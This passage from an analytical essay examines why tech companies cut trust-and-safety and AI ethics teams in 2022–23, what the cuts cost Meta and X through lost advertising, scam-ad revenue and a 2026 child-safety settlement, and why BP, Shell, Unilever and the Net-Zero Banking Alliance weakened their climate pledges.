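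The results for small teams are weaker evidence than they look. When a company cuts 6 percent of its jobs by closing whole teams, a few teams lose everyone and many lose no one, and reporters write about the teams that were closed. The size of the loss also depends on which group is counted. By Microsoft's count, it lost fewer than 10 of its "hundreds" of responsible AI jobs. If "hundreds" means at least 200, the loss was below 5 percent, no worse than in the rest of the company. But Microsoft decided who counted among those hundreds, and its figure leaves out the people it had moved off the ethics team in October.

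Meta's total is even less informative. *Tech layoffs shrink 'trust and safety' teams*, NBC News Clone's rewritten copy of an NBC News report, says a Meta spokesperson stated in February 2023 that more than 40,000 people worked on "safety and security", including 15,000 content reviewers. The few hundred reported cuts are about 1 percent of that number. But Blackwell found that Meta reported the same 40,000 in 2025, after the layoffs. Either the company replaced everyone it lost, or the figure is too broad and rounded to show the loss.

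Contractors complicate the count at Twitter as well. According to The Express Tribune's *Twitter further cuts staff overseeing global content moderation*, Irwin told Reuters that "thousands of people" did daily moderation work and that the January cuts had not affected them. Twitter had only about 2,500 employees left by then, so most of these moderators must have worked for outside firms. A percentage based on employees is therefore a poor measure of cuts to the moderation workforce.

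Postings on the job site Indeed with "trust and safety" in the title fell 70 percent between January 2022 and January 2023, PYMNTS reported, but technology companies were hiring less for every kind of role. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon have not published counts of all their safety staff, including contractors, before and after the layoffs using a consistent definition. These companies clearly closed or sharply reduced several safety teams, but it remains unknown whether they cut safety work more deeply than other work.

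### Why the companies made the cuts

General cost-cutting explains part of the reduction in these teams, but not its timing. Technology companies cut nearly 160,000 jobs in 2022 and another 101,000 by mid-February 2023. Meta dissolved its Responsible Innovation team two months before its first mass layoff, and three months before its own, Microsoft reduced its ethics team from about 30 people to seven. At the time, both companies were still reassigning staff rather than dismissing them.

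A hostile new owner can explain the cuts at Twitter, but not those at other companies. Musk had apparently decided to close the ethical AI team by the end of his first week running the company, and he later reinstated more than 6,000 banned accounts and disbanded the council of outside safety advisers. These decisions seem motivated more by disagreement with the work than by a desire to save money. But he kept most of the trust and safety department in the first round of layoffs, when he was cutting half the company and could easily have cut more.

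Twitter's finances would also have forced any owner who bought it on the same terms to make cuts. The purchase left the company with almost $13 billion of debt and interest of around $1.5 billion a year, or about $4.1 million a day. Musk put Twitter's losses in early November at $4 million a day. Moderation was still worth its cost, as the loss of advertisers had just shown, but the company needed cash at once.

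Katie Paul of the Tech Transparency Project, a research group, told Duffy that Twitter's early move "provided cover" for the other companies. Musk may have shown them that they could make deep cuts and keep operating. But Meta dissolved its Responsible Innovation team before he owned Twitter, so he cannot have prompted that decision.

Microsoft and Meta said the work had moved into product teams, and the Financial Times' source described a similar change at Twitch. This was at least partly true at Microsoft, where most of the ethics staff transferred. One argument for the arrangement is that an ethicist who sits with the designers sees problems sooner than one in a central office. Former members of Microsoft's ethics team doubted the work would survive the move. The company's Office of Responsible AI, which continued, wrote general principles, but employees said product staff often could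 not tell how to apply them until the ethics team showed them.

An ethicist moved into a product team reports to a manager with a launch date. If the ethicist can no longer delay the launch, the move amounts to decoupling. None of the companies published data that would settle this, such as how many launches its ethics staff delayed or changed before and after the move. There is less evidence for automation. Twitch outsourced some of its report handling, but a former employee told Duffy that the dismissed staff had been working on clearer policies and on preventing abuse, which contractors answering reports do not do.

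For Microsoft, a reversed business case is the most convincing explanation, because in the recording an executive gives staff the reason for a decision they opposed. Delay had become more expensive, although the team itself had not. Microsoft told investors that each percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year. At that rate, if the ethics team delayed the gain of one point by a week, Microsoft would lose about $38 million in revenue, many times the yearly pay of the team's seven members.

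The team had tried to make its own business case. In a 2022 memo on Bing Image Creator, a text-to-image tool, it warned that imitations of living artists' work could cause "brand damage" to Microsoft. It suggested blocking the use of artists' names and creating a marketplace for their work. Employees said that Microsoft launched the tool in several countries without doing either, while the company said that it had modified the tool in response to the memo. By then, executives had a larger profit to weigh against the one the ethics staff wanted to protect.

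Google's and Twitch's reasons are harder to judge. *Google parent Alphabet is slashing 12,000 jobs* (Love, Alba and Bergen, 2023) connects the Alphabet layoffs to investor pressure. That makes a reversal of the business case plausible for Jigsaw, since the unit sold little, but no executive has explained on record why Jigsaw lost a larger share of its staff than the rest of Google. At Meta, efficiency and the preference for engineers explain the 2023 cuts, and the earlier closure of Responsible Innovation looks more like a reorganization.

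### Which functions survived

When Zuckerberg announced Meta's second round of layoffs, he promised the company would still meet "all our critical and legal obligations". That is roughly what the platforms kept. Citron and Waldman argue that trust and safety turned into compliance rather than collapsing, with paperwork replacing a broader effort to make platforms healthy. Keller (2024), in *The Rise of the Compliant Speech Platform*, likewise describes moderation teams "run like factories and audited like investment banks". The European Union's Digital Services Act, which took effect in stages from late 2022, gave the largest platforms new duties to document and report on this work.

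Companies must also remove child sexual abuse material once they know of it, and no platform announced that it would stop. But by June 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory had found serious failings in how Twitter detected and removed it, according to show notes from Stanford Law School. A legal duty can keep a team in existence without ensuring that it has enough engineers.

Fraud prevention is protected differently, because a platform that fails to stop scams and spam may lose money directly through refunds, departing buyers and worthless advertising clicks. This work probably survived the layoffs better than ethics teams did, but companies did not publish staff numbers by function, so this is an inference from the incentives and the lack of reported closures.

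Most of the teams that closed or shrank sharply worked on harms to people who were not paying the company, such as voters misled by a false story, artists whose style a program could copy, and teenagers who felt worse after using Instagram. No US law required the teams, and the company seldom had to pay for the harm. In the survival formula, a legal duty adds fines to the exit cost, and fraud prevention has a benefit that the finance department can see, but misinformation research and AI ethics had neither a legal duty behind them nor a benefit visible to the finance department.

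The teams' results were also hard to measure. Irwin's test of "volume" favors a team that handles thousands of appeals a week over one meant to prevent a rare disaster or stop a bad product before release. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), based on interviews with ethics staff, also found that they struggled to prove or quantify their results.

Political opposition is a rival explanation for the pattern. Platformer's *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?* describes growing pressure on platforms to stop removing misinformation about Covid and vaccines. Hardly anyone opposes work against fraud or child abuse. Between November 2022 and November 2023, Meta, Twitter and YouTube dropped 17 policies against hate, harassment and misinformation, according to a count by the advocacy group Free Press, cited by the Shorenstein Center. Politics probably made misinformation teams easier to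 cut, but it doesn't explain the cuts to Microsoft's ethics team or Instagram's well-being group well, because their subjects were far less partisan.

Advertising offers some evidence that the law matters in its own right. Allen told Jackson that platforms built teams early to check advertisements because many countries regulate advertising, and that those teams kept gun sales out of British ads and prescription drugs out of European ones. Citron replied that in the United States the same companies claimed Section 230 protection for advertisements too. The same companies, selling the same product, staffed the work early where a government could punish them for neglecting it.

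## What happened to the platforms after the cuts

If trust and safety paid for itself, the companies that cut it should have lost money. Twitter, now X, lost about half its advertising revenue, but Meta's kept growing. Meta's largest legal bills came only in 2026, years after the conduct that led to them.

### Moderation and hate speech at X

In June 2023 Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, legally required X to disclose its safety staffing. eSafety's *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2024) compares staffing on the day before Musk's takeover with staffing seven months later.

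| X's staff worldwide | October 27, 2022 | May 31, 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust and safety engineers | 279 | 55 | −80% |
| All trust and safety staff, with contractors | 4,062 | 2,849 | −30% |
| Content moderators, employees | 107 | 51 | −52% |
| Content moderators, contractors | 2,613 | 2,305 | −12% |
| Public policy staff | 68 | 15 | −78% |

X kept most of the contractors who review user reports and dismissed most of the engineers. Its median time to answer a report of hateful conduct rose from 10 hours to 12 for public posts and from 16 to 28 for direct messages. The delay for direct messages matters more because X had no automated tools for finding hateful ones and relied on users to report them. X also received reports at a rate about 23 percent higher after the takeover. It upheld fewer than 1 percent of them both before and after, so it doesn't seem to have changed how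 it judged reported posts.

X also told the regulator, eSafety, that it had given reinstated accounts no extra scrutiny. X disclosed 6,103 reinstatements, which eSafety understood to include only Australian accounts. eSafety cited press reports of 62,000 reinstatements worldwide.

Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2025), in *X under Musk's leadership*, measured hate speech on the platform from January 2022 to June 2023. They searched for English-language posts containing slurs and used an automated toxicity score to exclude harmless uses. After Musk bought the platform, the weekly rate of hate speech was about 50 percent higher than in the months before, and it stayed high until at least May 2023. Likes on hateful posts doubled, which suggests more people saw them. X told eSafety that posts it had labeled as hateful reached 81 percent fewer people than other posts. Both can be true if X labeled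 only some of the hateful posts.

The increase began shortly before Musk took over, so the layoffs cannot have started it. Hickey and colleagues did not attribute it to any particular policy. *High prevalence of antagonizing rhetoric in trending topics on Twitter/X* (2026) also finds that hostile language in the platform's trending topics increased after September 2022, and treats the change of owner as one possible explanation. Users had known since April that Musk was buying the company, and some may have expected looser rules. The staff cuts and reinstatements could still have helped keep the rate high, but the timing alone can't establish that.

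### What X lost and how much it recovered

Musk said in July 2023 that Twitter's advertising revenue had fallen by about half. That November he endorsed an antisemitic post, and the watchdog group Media Matters published screenshots of advertisements next to pro-Nazi material. Apple, IBM, Disney and other companies then stopped advertising. Musk swore at them from a conference stage and told them not to come back.

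Twitter's revenue was about $5.1 billion in 2021, the last full year before the sale. The Wall Street Journal reported revenue of about $2.7 billion for 2024. The forecasting firm Emarketer expected advertising sales of about $2.3 billion for 2025, which would be the first yearly increase since the takeover but still about half the $4.5 billion of 2021. X had therefore recovered only a small part of the lost revenue going into 2026.

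X's earnings before interest, taxes and some other costs rose from $682 million in 2021 to about $1.25 billion in 2024, according to the Journal. Revenue had fallen by $2.4 billion, so costs must have fallen by about $3 billion. But interest on the debt from Musk's purchase, around $1.5 billion a year, would have used up those earnings.

Most of X's savings came from outside trust and safety. X removed 1,213 trust and safety jobs in the first seven months. At $200,000 a job, a high estimate for a workforce of mostly contractors, that saved about $243 million a year. Advertising sales in 2025 were still about $2.2 billion below their 2021 level. If the safety cuts caused at least a ninth of that loss, they cost X more than they saved.

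It is hard to say how much the cuts contributed to the loss of advertising, because advertisers were also reacting to Musk. He told CNBC in May 2023 that he would say what he wanted even if it lost him money. Owners who are willing to lose money for their convictions normally help to preserve a safety program, but Musk wanted fewer restrictions on speech, so his convictions worked against the program even while it was profitable.

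In August 2024, X also sued the World Federation of Advertisers and several of its members, accusing them of an illegal boycott. The federation had set up the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM) in 2019 to give advertisers common definitions of the content they did not want to fund. It denied wrongdoing but closed GARM within days of the lawsuit, saying the case had drained its resources.

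In Klein and Leffler's model, a firm keeps its promise because all its customers will leave if it cheats. The suit made it legally risky for advertisers even to discuss leaving together. The US Federal Trade Commission added to the pressure in June 2025, when it allowed the advertising group Omnicom to buy its rival Interpublic only if the merged company agreed not to steer clients' money away from publishers over their politics. Individual clients could still choose where to advertise.

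An Emarketer analyst attributed part of X's expected recovery to advertisers' fear of legal or financial repercussions if they stayed away. If that is right, some of the returning money is weak evidence that X had become a better place to advertise. A company that can afford litigation and has allies in government can reduce the revenue it loses by abandoning safety commitments, even after it has abandoned them.

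### Why Meta's advertisers stayed

On January 7, 2025, two weeks before Donald Trump returned to the presidency, Meta ended its US program of outside fact-checking, which it had started after the 2016 election. It replaced the fact-checkers with notes written by users and lifted some limits on posts about immigration and gender. Meta would use its automated systems mainly for illegal and severe material, such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud, and would mostly wait for a complaint before acting on lesser violations.

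Mark Zuckerberg defended the change as a return to free expression and said the old systems had removed too many innocent posts. He also admitted that Meta would catch "less bad stuff". Meta later reported about half as many enforcement mistakes in the United States, along with small increases in bullying and violent content. The program's political value had reversed, since fact-checking had once protected Meta from critics in Washington and now exposed it to a hostile incoming administration. Cost does not seem to have been the main motive.

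Advertisers did not punish Meta for the cuts. Its advertising revenue rose to $63.06 billion in the third quarter of 2026, from $50.08 billion a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). Meta has millions of advertisers, many of them small businesses that can see how many sales each ad brings in and have few equally good alternatives. Twitter depended far more on large brands, which worry about their image and could leave without losing many customers. The business case for moderation was therefore weaker at Meta, which had the larger audience, 3.64 billion people a day by September 2026.

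### A limit on the cost of stopping scams

Preventing fraud can reduce a platform's revenue because scammers also buy ads, although fraud prevention looked like one of the safer functions during the layoffs. In November 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters described internal documents in which Meta staff had estimated that about 10 percent of the company's 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. They put the revenue from scam ads with "higher legal risk" at $3.5 billion every six months.

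Horwitz also reported that in the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers was not allowed to take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15 percent of its total revenue. Meta took in about $90 billion in those six months, so the limit was about $135 million.

That is less than 4 percent of the $3.5 billion from the riskiest scam ads. If the limit was binding, the team had to leave at least 96 percent of that revenue alone, however good its evidence, and possibly more, because blocking honest advertisers by mistake would also have counted toward the limit. Hiring more investigators would not have helped once the team reached it. The limit capped lost sales, and it depended on Meta's revenue rather than on the amount of fraud.

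Meta's staff had also compared the revenue with the likely penalties. According to Horwitz, they expected fines of up to $1 billion, while the higher-risk ads brought in $7 billion a year. If a fine is the only cost of running the ads, a company that cares only about money will pay it and keep the ads.

The comparison leaves out victims' losses. A scammer keeps buying ads only if victims lose more than the ads cost, so $7 billion of advertising for actual scams implies more than $7 billion of losses to the public. Meta would have had a financial reason to prevent those losses only if fines, lawsuits or departing users made it bear enough of them.

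Under another rule, Meta banned an advertiser only when its systems rated fraud at least 95 percent certain, and it charged suspected advertisers below that threshold higher prices. The surcharge could discourage scammers, but Meta earned more from each one who paid it. Horwitz also reported that Meta's 2023 layoffs had eliminated the whole team handling advertisers' complaints about misuse of their brands, and that safety staff had been told to limit their use of computing power as the company put resources into virtual reality and AI.

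Meta disputed this account. Its spokesperson Andy Stone said the documents gave a selective view and that the 10 percent estimate was rough and had counted many legitimate ads. He added that user reports of scam ads had fallen 58 percent in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million scam ads in 2025. He also said the 0.15 percent figure was not a hard limit but came from a revenue projection of what enforcement would cost. Meta has not published records that show whether the team could have exceeded that amount if it had found more fraud than planned.

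### The child-safety settlement

A coalition of state attorneys general sued Meta in October 2023, alleging that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to keep young people hooked, misled the public about the risks and collected data on children under 13. The trial opened in Oakland, California, on August 18, 2026. The whistleblower Arturo Béjar testified that Meta's own studies had found that harmful experiences were much more common among young users than the company admitted (Ruwitch, 2026, *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial*).

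The states also questioned Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, about "Take a Break", a feature that nudged teenagers to close the app. They accused him of promoting it in public when very few teenagers used it. If they were right, the feature was an example of decoupling, because Meta could cite it as proof of its concern without losing much of the time teenagers spent on the app.

The two sides settled in the second week of the trial. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers entered the consent judgment on August 26, making the settlement a binding court order. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no liability.

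PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) sets out the terms from the court papers. Meta must limit users under 18 to two hours a day across its apps, lock them out from midnight to 6 a.m. and hide the number of likes on posts. Only a parent can loosen these defaults. Messaging and videos of at least 22 minutes do not count toward the two hours. Meta must also offer teenagers a feed without personalized recommendations and remove filters that imitate cosmetic surgery.

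According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), an independent auditor will check Meta's compliance and can take concerns to the attorneys general. The judgment also forbids Meta to make misleading statements about its safety features. If Meta's practices don't match its safety claims, the states have a remedy that its users and advertisers never had.

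PPC Land added up the court exhibits and calculated that Meta must pay about $12.2 billion over roughly a decade and could pay up to $17.2 billion. Meta (2026) put the total higher, at about $18 billion, and regarded $12.7 billion of that as firm.

Meta will owe the remaining $5 billion or so only if Snap, TikTok and YouTube come under comparable limits and the most profitable of them make comparable payments. Wider adoption would also tighten Meta's limit to one hour per app and extend the overnight block. Otherwise, Meta's time limits expire after five years and it keeps the money. The Daily Journal reported that the judge questioned whether the contingent payments would ever come due, since the other companies were not part of the case.

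This arrangement addresses one way a business case reverses. A teenager locked out of Instagram can open TikTok, so Meta loses advertising revenue while the teenager may be no better off. Meta's chief legal officer said the framework would work "if all our peers join us", and the company publicly urged TikTok and YouTube to do so. The point about competition is fair, though it also suits Meta's interest in having its rivals share the cost.

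### How late the bill came

Meta's $17.1 billion settlement was over 12 times larger than the next-largest technology privacy settlement of the previous four years, which Meta had reached with Texas for $1.4 billion (Hong, 2026, *Meta's $17.1 billion settlement will be over 12-times larger*). But it was far less than the roughly $200 billion sought by the four states that went to trial, according to Calvert (2026), in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*.

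It was also small next to Meta's income. The company recorded a charge of $9.89 billion in the third quarter of 2026, equal to about two weeks of revenue. Operating income was $12.99 billion and would have been about $22.88 billion without the charge. Meta spent $34.91 billion on capital projects that quarter. Patton (2026) reached the same conclusion in *For Meta, $10 Billion in Social Media-Related Legal Fees Is a Blip*. Investors seem to have agreed, since the shares rose as much as 7 percent after the results.

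The states sued Meta over the design of its apps and what it told the public. Much of that conduct came before the 2022–23 layoffs, so the settlement is not a penalty for the cuts. But Meta closed its Responsible Innovation team and reduced Instagram's well-being group, both of which had worked on harms of this kind. A manager deciding whether to keep these teams could have counted a future lawsuit among the costs of cutting them.

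That cost would have looked much smaller once discounted for delay. Meta owes the guaranteed money in ten yearly installments of about $1.17 billion, the last in January 2035. At the 10 percent discount rate used earlier, the full $12.2 billion was worth about $8.8 billion when Meta signed and about $6 billion in September 2022.

Suppose safer design would have cost Meta $1 billion a year in lost advertising over those four years, or about $3.2 billion in 2022 money. A company that cared only about profit would have made the change only if it thought such a settlement was more likely than not. Few people in 2022 could have been that confident, because the largest privacy penalty Meta had paid by then was $5 billion, to the Federal Trade Commission in 2019. The $1 billion is an assumption, but it seems plausible given that researchers at Harvard estimated Instagram earned about $4 billion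 from American users aged 13 to 17 in 2022.

Meta may owe more. Claims by individuals and school districts survive the settlement, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026), and Meta had already warned investors of claims in the "tens of billions of dollars" (Swift, *Some Big Tech companies faced big legal, regulatory bills this quarter*, 2025). On October 21, 2026, a judge ordered Meta to pay New Mexico $25 billion after a jury found that it had deceived users in a case related to Cambridge Analytica, the firm whose use of Facebook data newspapers exposed in 2018 (The Straits Times, *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race*, 2026). The award is about twice the guaranteed part of the settlement with the states, so the total may be large enough to change the business case for safety.

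Regulators were similarly slow to penalize X, and the penalty was far smaller. The European Commission fined it €120 million in December 2025, more than three years after the takeover, for its paid verification badges and its failure to open advertising and research data. Advertisers had reacted within weeks of the takeover, since they could see the problem themselves and leave without a court's permission.

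### Who paid

Musk and the investors who had joined him bore much of the cost of his decisions at X. In March 2025 his AI company, xAI, bought X in a share deal that valued it at $33 billion after debt, close to what the investors had put in. Musk controlled both companies, so the price is weak evidence that the business had recovered.

At Meta the cost fell on the shareholders, including people who bought shares long after the events in the lawsuits. Zuckerberg is one of the largest shareholders, so he lost money too, but he holds a majority of the votes, so the others cannot remove him. Some shareholders sued for $8 billion to make Meta's leaders pay personally for earlier privacy violations. Zuckerberg and the other defendants settled in July 2025, and the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg and Meta reach settlement seeking $8 billion* (2025) reported that the lawyers did not disclose the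 terms in court.

A manager who cut a safety team in 2022 could show the saving in that year's budget. When Meta recorded the charge four years later, that manager might have been promoted or working somewhere else. The employees who had argued for more caution often lost their jobs. The states may spend their share on crisis lines, school counselors and after-school programs, but many of the teenagers who used Instagram in 2022 will be adults before most of the money arrives.

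## Climate pledges that companies weakened or dropped

Climate pledges are easier to check than safety staffing, because many name a quantity and a year. Around 2020, hundreds of large companies promised to reach net zero, meaning they would remove as much greenhouse gas from the air as they still emitted. Some of the best-known companies later weakened their promises. BP published the returns it expected from its green businesses and from the oil and gas it came to prefer.

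### Why climate action looked profitable in 2020

In 2020 a company could reasonably expect to profit from a climate pledge. Interest rates were near zero, which favored wind and solar farms because owners pay most of the cost before they sell any power. Electricity from new large solar plants cost about 85 percent less than in 2010. The European Union was preparing stricter carbon rules, so acting early looked cheaper than acting late. In January, Larry Fink, head of the asset manager BlackRock, told chief executives that climate risk was investment risk. Oil looked like a poor business by comparison because the pandemic had cut demand so sharply that one American oil price briefly fell below zero in April.

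Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 pushed oil and gas prices up. The US Federal Reserve then raised its interest rate from near zero to above 5 percent by mid-2023. Texas had already passed a law limiting the state's business with financial firms that boycott energy companies, and other Republican-led states took similar steps. In January 2025, Donald Trump began withdrawing the United States from the Paris climate agreement, and that summer Congress cut short the tax credits for wind and solar power. The EU and the United States also retreated from the stricter climate reporting rules they were expected to impose.

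Higher interest rates hurt renewable energy more than most businesses. Suppose a wind farm costs $1 billion and earns 7 percent a year over 25 years, or about $86 million in cash annually. If a company's capital costs 4 percent, that income is worth $1.34 billion, so the farm is a good investment. At 8 percent it is worth about $916 million, less than the farm cost. An oil field also loses value when rates rise, but it usually pays back sooner, and in 2022 higher oil prices more than made up for the loss.

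### BP's target for producing less oil

In August 2020 BP announced that by 2030 it would produce 40 percent less oil and gas than in 2019. BP's *Form 6-K* (2020), a filing for American investors, also set out plans to raise low-carbon investment from about $500 million to $5 billion a year and to stop exploring in new countries. The chairman, Helge Lund, said that society and consumers were moving energy markets toward low carbon, and that in those markets "bp can compete and create value". The chief executive, Bernard Looney, also gave a moral reason, calling the coming decade critical in the fight against climate change. But he told employees in a note that oil and gas would pay for the change.

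BP's planned cut in output would have reduced the world's emissions by less than it seemed. According to S&P Global's *BP to spend up to $16 bil more by 2030* (2023), BP intended to sell fields producing about 600,000 barrels a day within five years. These sales made up more than half of the planned cut. Selling a field moves its emissions into another company's accounts, but customers still burn the oil if the buyer keeps pumping.

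BP has since revised the target twice. The output figures below count gas as the amount of oil that would hold the same energy.

| Plan | Output planned for 2030, barrels a day | Change from 2019 | Planned green spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | about 1.5 million | −40% | about $5 billion a year by 2030 |
| February 2023 | about 2.0 million | −25% | $7–9 billion a year by 2030 |
| February 2025 | 2.3–2.5 million | −4% to −12% | $1.5–2 billion a year |

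The spending figures are not fully comparable because the 2020 figure covers only low-carbon energy, while the 2023 figure also includes convenience stores and vehicle charging.

BP made the first revision on the day it reported a record profit of about $27.6 billion for 2022. It could afford green projects, and planned to spend up to $8 billion more on them by 2030 and up to $8 billion more on oil and gas. BP (2023) expected the extra green spending to add $2 billion to its 2030 earnings before interest, tax and depreciation, and the same sum spent on oil and gas to add $3–4 billion. It forecast returns above 15 percent from bioenergy and from stores and electric vehicle charging combined, but only 6–8 percent from renewable power, before any gain from borrowing.

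None of those forecasts shows the green businesses losing money. BP's business case for them reversed largely because oil and gas had become a more profitable use of the same money.

BP also seems to have regarded the high prices as temporary. S&P Global reported that BP raised its assumed oil price up to 2030 from $60 to $70 a barrel but left its long-term assumption at $45, because it still expected demand to fall as the world moved away from oil. A company that expects a short reversal has a reason to wait it out, unless it can abandon its pledge with little consequence, as BP could. The company did not put the decision to shareholders, and at the annual meeting that followed, 90 percent of votes went to re-elect Lund. A resolution asking for targets in line with the Paris agreement won 16.75 percent, according to Morningstar.

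BP also said in its 2023 announcement that its reported output was already about 40 percent below the 2019 total. That was true only because BP had stopped counting its share of production by the Russian oil company Rosneft, which the 2020 target had never covered. BP had decided to sell its Rosneft shares after Russia invaded Ukraine.

### The 2025 reset

On February 26, 2025, BP abandoned its planned cut in oil and gas production altogether. In *Growing shareholder value* (2025), BP raised oil and gas investment to about $10 billion a year, with expected returns above 15 percent, and reduced spending on transition businesses by more than $5 billion a year. It had produced about 2.36 million barrels a day, so its new goal for 2030 meant roughly level or slightly higher output. In a footnote, the company also retired all the aims it had first announced on August 4, 2020.

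BP replaced them with four main targets, for cash flow, debt, costs and returns, which it planned to use in setting pay. Lund, who was still chairman, said the new direction focused on cash flow, returns and value. Murray Auchincloss, who had succeeded Looney, told investors that BP's optimism about a fast transition had been "misplaced" and that "we went too far, too fast", according to E&E News' *BP embraces oil and gas, snubs renewables in corporate reset*.

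Investors had pressed BP for a reset like this. Elliott Investment Management, an activist fund that buys stakes in companies to push for change, had built a 5 percent holding in BP, which had done worse than Shell and Exxon, according to Reuters' *BP cuts renewable investment and boosts oil and gas in strategy shift* (2025). But Elliott probably did not start the reset, since news of its stake came out only that February and Lund said the board had been working on the new direction for 12 months. The fund more likely made it harder for BP to settle for a smaller change.

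BP's net profit for 2025 fell 86 percent to $55 million after it wrote off about $4 billion on transition businesses (Free Malaysia Today, *BP’s annual profit slides 86% on lower oil prices, write-down*, 2026). Auchincloss had already lost his job, and his successor, Meg O'Neill, took over in April 2026. BP sold most of its clean-energy venture investments in July and announced a further charge of $3–4.5 billion in October, mostly on its transition businesses (Norman, *BP braces for hit of up to $4.5bn*, 2026).

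Dow Jones' *BP's New CEO to Outline Strategy as Balance Sheet Strengthens* (2026) reported that O'Neill has also put BP's US biogas business up for sale. In 2023 BP had expected returns above 15 percent from bioenergy, and biogas was one of the few green areas it kept in its 2025 reset. A program that survives one round of cuts because it looks profitable can therefore still be up for sale a year later.

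A write-off records a fall in what a company expects to earn from an asset, and those expectations fall when the company decides to stop investing in it. The write-offs therefore don't prove that the green investments were bad from the start, although Dow Jones blamed much of BP's heavy debt on an expensive move into renewable energy that failed to deliver the promised returns.

The business case for the new oil spending is also a forecast. BP's profit rose to $8.46 billion in the third quarter of 2026, from $2.21 billion a year earlier, according to Dow Jones' *BP Slashes Net Debt as Earnings Soar* (2026). But conflict in the Middle East had raised oil prices and refining margins, so the result is weak evidence about fields that BP has yet to develop. The Australasian Centre for Corporate Responsibility (ACCR), a shareholder campaign group, calculated that each dollar the industry had spent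 on conventional exploration since 2000 had destroyed 71 cents of value on average. ACCR's *BP results leave shareholders waiting for evidence of upstream spending discipline* argues that BP has still not shown that its new projects will do better. BP is due to present its next strategy on December 15, 2026.

### The climate duty that BP could not drop

BP must still publish extra information about climate change, despite its board's attempt to end the requirement. Shareholders imposed it through special resolutions in 2015 and 2019, which are therefore part of BP's constitution. In April 2026 the board asked shareholders to revoke both resolutions, arguing that newer reporting laws had largely superseded them. *Vote on Resolution 23 at BP P.L.C*, a page from the investor network Principles for Responsible Investment, records the wealth manager Rathbones' objection that the 2019 resolution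 ties BP's reporting to the Paris agreement.

BP's board needed 75 percent of the vote to cut the company's climate reporting, according to Alliance News' *BP shareholders reject management bid to cut climate impact reporting* (2026). It got 47.47 percent, as BP's *Annual General Meeting (AGM) 2026 poll results* (2026) show. Management had been able to retire BP's output target in a footnote because it had set that target and could withdraw it without a vote. The disclosure duty also costs far less to keep, though, since it requires BP to report on its strategy, not to produce less oil.

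Even BP's critics made their case in financial terms. City AM's *BP suffers shareholder revolt over climate U-turn at crunch AGM* reported that Legal & General, BP's eighth-largest shareholder, said it was "deeply concerned" about the reversal and called climate change a financially material risk to its clients' portfolios. A large investor like this owns shares across the whole economy, so damage from climate change can cost it money even when BP profits. A resolution asking BP to show that new oil and gas projects would be worth their cost, backed by several pension funds, won 25.85 percent of the vote.

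### Shell and Unilever

Shell changed its targets less than BP did. In 2021 it promised to cut emissions per unit of energy sold, known as carbon intensity, by 20 percent by 2030 and 45 percent by 2035, compared with 2016. In March 2024 it loosened the 2030 target to 15–20 percent and dropped the 2035 target, citing uncertainty about the pace of the energy transition. It kept its goal of net zero by 2050 and added an aim to cut emissions from customers' use of its oil products by 15–20 percent between 2021 and 2030.

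Shell could have lowered its carbon intensity by selling more clean electricity alongside the same amount of oil. It chose profit over volume in its power business, and gave this as a reason for weakening its 2030 target. In 2021 it had also expected its oil output to fall by 1–2 percent a year until 2030. In 2023 it decided to hold output steady instead, saying it had already made the reduction. Much of that reduction came from selling its fields in the Permian Basin of Texas to ConocoPhillips.

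The consumer-goods company Unilever had long been a leading advocate of the idea that responsible brands grow faster. In April 2024, under a new chief executive, it replaced its promise to halve its use of new plastic by 2025 with targets of a 30 percent reduction by 2026 and 40 percent by 2028. It had cut its use by about 18 percent by 2023. It also postponed its deadline for making all its plastic packaging reusable, recyclable or compostable from 2025 to 2030 for rigid packaging and 2035 for flexible packaging, such as sachets.

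Unilever had pledged that all its direct suppliers would pay a living wage by 2030. It replaced this with a narrower pledge that suppliers accounting for half its spending would sign up to the goal by 2026, but kept its target of net zero by 2039. The company said it wanted fewer goals, and ones it could deliver. That explanation is more believable for plastic, where it was far behind schedule, than for wages, where the deadline was still six years away.

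### How the Net-Zero Banking Alliance came apart

A company that fears being undercut by rivals can try to make its promise jointly with them. When one bank alone refuses to finance a new oil field, another bank collects the fees and the field goes ahead anyway. No large bank loses this business to another if they all refuse. In April 2021, 43 banks founded the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, convened by the United Nations, and promised to cut the emissions they finance to net zero by 2050, with interim targets for 2030. The alliance eventually grew to more than 140 members.

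Because the alliance's members had made their promise jointly, they could be accused of breaking competition law, which restricts agreements among rivals not to deal with a customer. A bank acting alone would have been unlikely to face that accusation. In October 2022, 19 Republican state attorneys general demanded documents from the six largest American banks about their part in the alliance. A committee of the House of Representatives investigated what its chairman called a climate cartel. In November 2024, Texas and ten other states sued the asset managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, accusing them of conspiring to reduce coal production, which the firms denied.

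Trump won the presidential election three weeks before that lawsuit, and Goldman Sachs left the alliance nine days after it, on December 6. Wells Fargo followed on December 20, Citigroup and Bank of America on December 31, Morgan Stanley on January 2 and JPMorgan on January 7. The six largest American banks had all left within five weeks, and the states never had to prove in court that the alliance was illegal. Large Canadian banks began to leave later in January, and several Japanese banks in March.

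Each departure made the next one easier. Suppose the first bank to leave loses $50 million through bad publicity, and each later bank loses $10 million less than the one before it because reporters and campaigners have more targets. A bank that expects membership to cost it $35 million would leave once two others had gone. Each departure therefore lowers the exit cost in the survival formula. It also increases the shortfall from staying, because the banks that left can take the business that members refuse, and hostile politicians have fewer members to pursue.

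In April 2025 the remaining members of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance voted to relax the rule that their targets must fit with limiting warming to 1.5°C. HSBC still left in July, and Barclays and UBS left in August. The alliance then suspended its work and asked members whether it should become a body that publishes guidance and has no members. They agreed, and it stopped operating on October 3.

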